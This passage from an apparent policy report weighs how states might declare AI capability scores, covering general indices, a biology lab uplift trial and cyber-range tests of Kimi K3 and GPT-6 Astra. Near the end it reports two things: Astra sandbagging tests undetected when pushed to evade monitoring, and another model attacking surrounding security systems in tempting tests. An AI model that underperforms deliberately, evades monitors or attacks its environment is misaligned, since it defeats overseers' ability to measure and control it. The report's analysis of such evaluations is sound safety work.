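The set has also changed over time. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on eight tests. That evaluation used two different cyber tests, had no abstract reasoning test, and calculated no overall index. Replacing tests is sensible when the best models score above 95% on the old ones, but a suspicious reader cannot easily tell whether tests were replaced for that reason or to get a better result. The earlier evaluation offers some support for CAISI's finding on cyber. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics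 tests, but scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, one of the cyber tests.

CAISI has the same good reason as METR to keep tests private, because developers can train on public ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. If states declared scores, they could reduce the conflict by giving the private tests to an organisation that neither side controls. CAISI partly did this with ARC-AGI-2, whose questions come from the ARC Prize Foundation.

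### Epoch's index as a second opinion

Epoch publishes the best-known independent index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a model's capability is 0.5 above a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 62% when the slope is 1 and 88% when the slope is 4. CAISI's formula has no slope, and CAISI fits it to single tasks. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and their method didn't need a score for every model on every benchmark.

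Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects them. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, the original benchmark counts roughly double. A state that wanted to emphasise mathematics could add several similar mathematics tests and truthfully say it had assigned no weights.

The scale is arbitrary too. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two governments would have to agree on such reference points before exchanging figures. They would also have to expect revisions, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's value even if nobody has retested it.

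In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 160 in July 2026, with an interval from 158 to 165. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's eight-month gap is within that range. But Brand and Lambert note that the gap on the ECI has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, while CAISI's chart shows it widening.

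One difference between the two indices may be how they treat cyberattack. Epoch calculates a separate cyber index from many tests that are not in its general index, and CAISI has since calculated a cyber index too. Separate indices are better for a state declaration because the reader can tell whether a rise came from mathematics or from hacking.

Even leaving cyber aside, a single score may not be enough to describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, in which he found that two dimensions explain most of the variation between models. The first is close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weaker at mathematics and vision.

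### The lag in months

The figure that politicians would remember from CAISI's report is probably the eight months. A capability lag is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale. But there are several ways to calculate it, and they disagree. One compares a model with the nearest leading models just above and below it. Another fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scaling01 tried both on the ECI and on a commercial index from Artificial Analysis:

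| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The ECI value used for this comparison was the analyst's preliminary estimate, so the second column is rough. The first column comes from an index that gives 58% of its weight to coding and agentic tasks. According to scaling01, this makes the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

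Epoch AI's figures raise a similar difficulty. The best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the closed ones on average since January 2026, and Epoch puts the average lag at four months. But at the frontier's average speed of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Because the frontier moves in jumps, dividing the gap by its average speed can give a different lag from finding when the frontier was last at the open models' level.

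Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst reported that the best Chinese models trailed US ones by only 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure came from LiveBench, a public test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Four days later, the state-owned China Daily reported the same 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading US model 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and cited Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between two slightly older models. Each government could therefore choose a published figure that suited it.

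A lag calculated from public release dates also leaves out the systems that each country's companies are using internally, and military planners would care about those systems most. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its employees had been using a model of that name since 24 February.

The lag also affects how much time governments think they have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fears about China's talent, electricity and data keep people feeling that the race is close, whatever the indices show. If she is right, declaring a precise lag would calm American officials less than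 one might expect.

The usual lag is also the wrong number for a government deciding how long it can pause. It measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, but the government needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about five months by the usual measure, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch. That forecast could easily be wrong, because it assumes that both countries' trends continue.

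### What a declared index would tell a rival

An index gives a rival's defence ministry a reasonable idea of which country has the stronger AI systems, but it is less useful for judging what each country's armed forces can do with them. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that military power will depend on adopting good-enough systems quickly and at scale, and not only on having the best model. V4 Pro's score of 800 does not account for the supply of chips to run it or for its running cost. DeepSeek acknowledged that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers, but CAISI found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

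Rivals could also read too much into a change in the index. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but when progress had not accelerated, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. That error rate may be acceptable for researchers who can check other evidence, but a defence ministry might respond to a false alarm by speeding up its own programme.

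An index is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A very low score is somewhat reassuring, as with the time horizon, but models with the same higher score can pose very different dangers. A system could match DeepSeek's average of 63 while scoring 71% on the cyber test, as GPT-5.5 did, if it scored about ten points lower than DeepSeek in each of the other domains. CAISI's index also has general science questions but no test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Nor does it reflect safeguards. Someone worried about criminals might reasonably fear a model scoring 800 that anyone can download and alter more than one scoring 1,260 behind a company's filters.

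Declaring an index score for a released open-weight model reveals almost nothing, because other states can test the model themselves. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without DeepSeek's cooperation, on the kind of cloud hardware that can be rented. Chinese testers could examine GPT-5.5 only through whatever access they could get from OpenAI or its partners, so they would learn more from a declared score for a closed model, and still more from a score for an unreleased one.

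With CAISI's equal weights, a state could not publish its overall index and its harmless domain scores while keeping its cyber score secret, because readers could work it out by subtraction. DeepSeek's five domain averages add up to about 315, and the four without cyber add up to about 283, which leaves a cyber score of 32%.

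## Biological risk scores and the 2026 laboratory trial

A state that wanted to reassure others about biological weapons could declare how well its AI systems answer questions about laboratory work, how much they help people in a real laboratory, or whether they have crossed a danger threshold. In 2025 the leading models beat specialists on the questions but made no clear difference in the largest laboratory trial, and their developers added safeguards anyway. A government could have truthfully declared any of these facts, and each would have given a different impression.

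### Questions that models answer better than specialists

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

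Testers can run such a test on every new model, but a declared percentage needs to come with a description of the questions used. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version and leaves out the 172 questions that require images, so its results come from the other 107. Two states could both report a score on "the Virology Capabilities Test" after giving their systems quite different sets of questions.

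Researchers can also give the questions to people who have AI help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They also outperformed experts on some tasks. But on the virology test they scored only 28%, far below what recent models score alone. Some of that gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones. The rest suggests that novices don't make full use of a model's abilities.

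### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

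The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured capability without those safeguards.

Participants worked on five tasks that together model how someone might produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory of supplies that included irrelevant items, but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

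Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, and five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Core sequence, modelled | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical single task, modelled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

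Hong and colleagues added the modelled estimates afterwards because so few people had finished. Their model pools the results of all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. The estimated uplift on a typical task is about 1.4 times, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32 times, so the uplift for a typical task should not be multiplied across tasks.

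AI helped more clearly with partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without.

### What the null result rules out

A null result means that chance could explain the difference between the groups. With only nine successes in the whole trial, chance could explain even a large difference. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval for the core sequence allows a rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. AI might have cut people's chances of success by three quarters or more than doubled them.

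Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect, given how few people in the internet group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have found one 73% of the time. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

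The trial does make very large effects unlikely, since a fivefold uplift is far outside all the intervals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. A declaration should have roughly the same effect on governments that disagree about a danger.

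The result may not hold for other people or other tasks. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attacker working alone would face more obstacles. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have done better. The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained scientists, who may need much less help to do something dangerous. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

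The models' age is an even bigger limitation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

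The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. Still, bad advice from the models now looks like a substantial part of the explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

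No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet, so a government that declared "no significant uplift" today would rely on evidence about models more than a year old.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. This trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, while two leading sets of biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR accepts that results may arrive after a model's release, because a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model it controls. A company cannot do that after publishing the model's weights, so a state whose companies release open-weight models would need the results before release.

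### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A question test starts with an expert's clear description of the problem, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and recognise when the advice is bad. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

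Models may also be better at answering questions than at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision, then compared the agents' choices with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This was a company's own small test, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's is not always a mistake. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that existing tests with questions based on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, in which experiments fail and observations conflict.

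Question tests are easy to run, and a low score used to be fairly strong reassurance, because a model that can't answer basic questions about an experiment is unlikely to be much help with one. Companies relied on this until their models outscored the experts. A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, because knowing the answers is only part of carrying out an experiment. A good trial with current models would now reassure other governments more than any question score, because it measures something much closer to what they fear.

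### "Crossed" and "not crossed"

The shortest declaration would state only whether a system had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found that the model's remaining weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company released the model with expanded biological safeguards.

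OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is a "High" rating for biological capability, which it adopted as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model might help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. A one-word declaration of "crossed" could mean either that a developer had shown that a model posed this danger or that it could not rule the danger out, which is a much weaker finding.

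The difference matters a lot to a foreign reader. Suppose another government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system would seriously help novices.

- A cautious developer declares "crossed" for every dangerous system and, because it cannot be sure, for half of the safe ones. After "crossed", the chance of danger rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. After "not crossed", it falls to zero.
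- A developer that insists on proof declares "crossed" for half of the dangerous systems and none of the safe ones. After "crossed", the chance is 100%. After "not crossed", it is still 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

Caution therefore makes a result of "not crossed" more reassuring and a result of "crossed" less alarming. It makes "crossed" more common too, and if every leading system gets that result, other governments learn little from it. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

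CB-2 still distinguishes between systems, but the judgment is harder. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this much less clear than its earlier judgments. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only "not crossed" would omit both the uncertainty and the potential help to attackers.

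The wording of the threshold has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's policy, describes an earlier version that covered helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the revised version, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A state that made a similar change between two annual declarations would ideally answer under both definitions.

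Neither answer covers later changes to safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85% after its release, because it was blocking too many harmless ones. Anthropic kept its blocks on dual-use work in fields such as virology. The change substantially affected users' access to the model's biological knowledge without changing its capabilities.

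### What the scores tell a rival, and what they give away

Biological scores of the CB-1 type are nearly useless for judging the military balance. A government that wanted known biological weapons could employ trained biologists, so it would gain little from a system that helps beginners. Terrorists and other small groups without their own experts would gain most. Other states have good reason to care about this risk, since an outbreak can cross borders and may not start in the country that built the AI system.

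CB-2 is more relevant to the military balance. A system that could replace the world's leading specialists might help a state weapons programme that lacked them, and rivals would want to know that it existed. If a state declared that its system had crossed the CB-2 threshold, its rivals' defence ministries would worry as well as their health officials.

The content of the tests is often more sensitive than the scores. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Another test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. A government that published separate results for each pathogen would show attackers where AI helps most. Publishing a detailed threat model, which describes how an attack might unfold and which steps would be hardest, could be worse.

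Developers already hold back some of this material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions, and Active Site asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing its trial. Governments could exchange total scores and scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. They could also let a few foreign specialists inspect the questions, but those best qualified to check them would also be among the most able to misuse them.

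### Could testing look like a weapons programme?

A rival might read extensive biological testing as interest in weapons. To measure how much a system helps people work with dangerous pathogens, a government needs experts on those pathogens and perhaps a laboratory where it can watch novices work. It would need much the same expertise and facilities to explore using the system for an attack.

Defensive research on biological weapons has long caused the same suspicion, which the Biological Weapons Convention's annual declaration is meant to reduce. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), the declaration forms now cover research centres and laboratories, national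 biological defence programmes, past offensive and defensive programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and relevant laws.

The most treaty members to submit reports in a single year is 113, about 60% of the 189. By 12 September 2025, 108 had reported that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record. Many governments are evidently willing to describe work that others could misread. But the figures don't show why the rest don't report. Some may fear suspicion, while others may have few facilities to report or nobody to fill in the forms.

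A high number of reports also does not show that they reassured anyone. The treaty has no system for verifying them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who studied the declarations, cite low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of the reports. The UN publishes a report only if the state that submitted it agrees (UNODA, *CBM statistics*, 2024).

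The convention's experience gives modest support to the idea that states can declare sensitive biological work without treating the declaration as an admission of wrongdoing. Routine probably helps, because if every member answers the same questions by 15 April each year, no government draws attention to itself simply by replying, as it might well do by volunteering a large set of pathogen test results on its own. States could therefore ask every participant for the same few results, along with who ran the tests and why, and let those that had done no testing say so.

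An AI declaration would be harder to check through site visits. Foreign experts could visit a vaccine factory if its government allowed them to. But a team that asks a model virology questions needs only a few computers, and visitors could learn very little by looking at them.

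## The joint US and UK cyber test of Kimi K3

Testing how well a model can break into computers requires no laboratory, so results can come quickly. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, government testers at Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August.

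The assessment resembles a declared hazard score, except that two governments were reporting on a model from a third country. Cyber scores are particularly awkward to declare because a rival can also read them as ratings of a weapon.

### A simulated company and 41 real flaws

UK AISI and CAISI used two kinds of test. One was a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent starts with a foothold and tries to carry out an attack. Their range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A range mainly tests whether a system can sustain a long attack, using what it finds on one machine to reach the next.

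*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests a narrower skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model gets a description of the flaw and the developer's fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Criminals are in much the same position when a company has published an update that many customers haven't installed.

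Lee and Brumley record 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most severe outcome. Many earlier tests counted any crash as a success. A program, not a human or AI judge, checks each milestone. In their own tests in May, the public models usually reached the flaw and often caused a crash. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved the most severe outcome on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to do so, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own software tools.

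Small differences in procedure can change the ranking. At one intermediate stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. When Lee and Brumley's software prompted the models during the task, for example by telling them to submit what they had, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended early with technical errors. Two governments comparing scores would have to agree on such prompts as well as on the list of flaws.

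### How far behind Kimi K3 was

The assessment compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and with an average of the leading US models, which it did not name.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws with the most severe outcome, of 41 | about 20 | 0 | 0 |

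Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the US models through the simulated network and earned 42% of their ExploitBench score, but it never achieved the most severe outcome. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score 32% without completing an attack. A Chinese official could cite the 60% figure, an American official could cite the failure to achieve the most severe outcome, and both would be reporting the same assessment accurately.

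Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. That run raises its average, since the other nine must have averaged only about step 15. The two best closed models had completed the range in six and seven attempts out of ten. With samples this small, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with anywhere from 35% to 93%. Zero successes on 41 flaws would not be surprising even if the true rate were as high as 8%, assuming the flaws were a random sample of similar ones.

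UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, that it does not penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms, and that its designers built in a route for the attack. The agencies also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of cyber tests on the model once the weights were public.

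CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a cyber index, which it calculates with the same statistical method as its general index. Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on many kinds of cyber task. Kimi K3's margin of error is therefore wider, and the index leaves out its relatively better performance in the range.

A separate cyber index is still worth having because a model's cyber ability can differ from its overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to a US model six months older in overall ability, and to one four months older in cyber ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro had shown the opposite pattern, with cyber among its weakest subjects.

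### Who can use the ability

The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights within days. It later did so, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

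The table therefore compares the models' abilities fairly but is misleading about who can use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the customers they trust could complete the 28.5 steps with the US models, while anyone with enough hardware can complete the 17 steps with Kimi K3. The assessment has no figure for how far criminals could get with the US models' safeguards on.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would catch some of the requests the model didn't refuse. But OpenAI ran the test itself on its own set of requests, and a determined gang can keep trying new ones.

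The same model can also have several levels of access. OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra apply to the version available to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not to the default version. A government that declared a cyber score would have to state which version it tested and who can use that version.

### Scores that last a few months

UK AISI calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks alone, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

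UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task to keep the models comparable. The limit is low, and without it the best models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, even with the limit. UK AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

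A model's name isn't enough to identify what the testers measured. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one UK AISI first tested, and became the first model to complete a second range, called Cooling Tower. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A state could declare an early version's score and be technically truthful while its companies used a much better version.

ExploitBench was useful for testing the best systems for less than four months. Lee and Brumley published it in mid-May, and on 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen material from the public test during training, so it built a second test with 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

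Models have also solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. It took five months to build and imitates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

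The range again had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. However, the agency regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

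With progress this fast, a yearly cyber declaration would be out of date for most of the year. A quarterly one might be useful, but the testers would have to keep building new ranges, and each would take months.

### What counts as "Critical"

A state could avoid the problem of ageing tests by declaring which danger threshold its best system has crossed. OpenAI rates cyber ability as "High" or, above that, "Critical". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

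GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. The separate announcements let readers distinguish suspicion from a positive finding, which a statement saying only that Astra had crossed the threshold would not have done. ExploitBench alone could not have established that Astra met the threshold, because it gives the model the flaws to exploit. OpenAI also relied on experts who had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

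Other testers may disagree about how well protected a target has to be. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two companies may have chosen different targets. A foreign government that saw only the word "Critical" would not know that they differed, or which to believe.

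Low results are also easier to fake than high ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. A government could order its system to fail, and foreign observers reading the system's reasoning might not notice. The government would struggle to fake success on a range that the observers had built and controlled. So a declared high cyber score deserves more trust than a low one, although a low score would be more reassuring.

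### What a rival's cyber command would learn

Of the scores considered so far, cyber results are the most informative about military strength, because breaking into networks is already part of military work. A general has to guess how a long time horizon or a high mathematics score would help an army. Press coverage of Kimi K3 immediately linked its cyber results to national power. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a comparison of Chinese and American "hacking power".

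Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further and ranks US and Chinese models on a "Cyber Weapon Index". Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, and it wants the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch". Officials who think the same way would see a declared cyber score as a count of weapons, whatever the declaring government intended.

These results are an incomplete guide to the risk. Booz Allen warns that a model's results understate the risk from a complete system with good tools. The tests also omit much of what a military operation requires, especially staying hidden. Irregular found that Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. A spy agency that needs to remain in a network for months may have gained much less from Astra than the range results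 suggest.

A system's cost could matter as much as its skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost about $168,000. An agency that could afford only a few skilled attack teams could use such a system to attempt far more attacks at once. If a state declared only the success rate, other states could not tell how many attacks it could afford.

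The score of a released model is also a poor guide to one country's advantage. The US and Chinese militaries can both download Kimi K3, so its score of 17 steps gives neither side an edge. The score shows roughly how good Moonshot's developers were in July, but not what China holds in secret. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private.

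### How far the result reassures anyone

Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 was some reassurance for people who maintain heavily protected software such as browsers, but its one completed attack in ten attempts was bad news for small organisations. If the true success rate is 10%, a gang that already has initial access to 50 such networks could expect to take over five. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

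CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that tests should measure how much closer a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm, compared with the tools that attacker already has. By that measure, publishing Kimi K3's weights gave attackers about six more steps rather than 17, because they could already download GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. The gain might be smaller for a criminal who already had good hacking tools and larger for a beginner. UK AISI and CAISI did not test people working with the model, so their figures cannot confirm either difference.

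A cyber score is also relevant to loss of control, because a system may need to break through security to escape its operators. But more capable systems are not always more inclined to misuse their abilities. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra in none. This result would reassure other governments more if outsiders repeated it, because Astra is also better at evading monitors.

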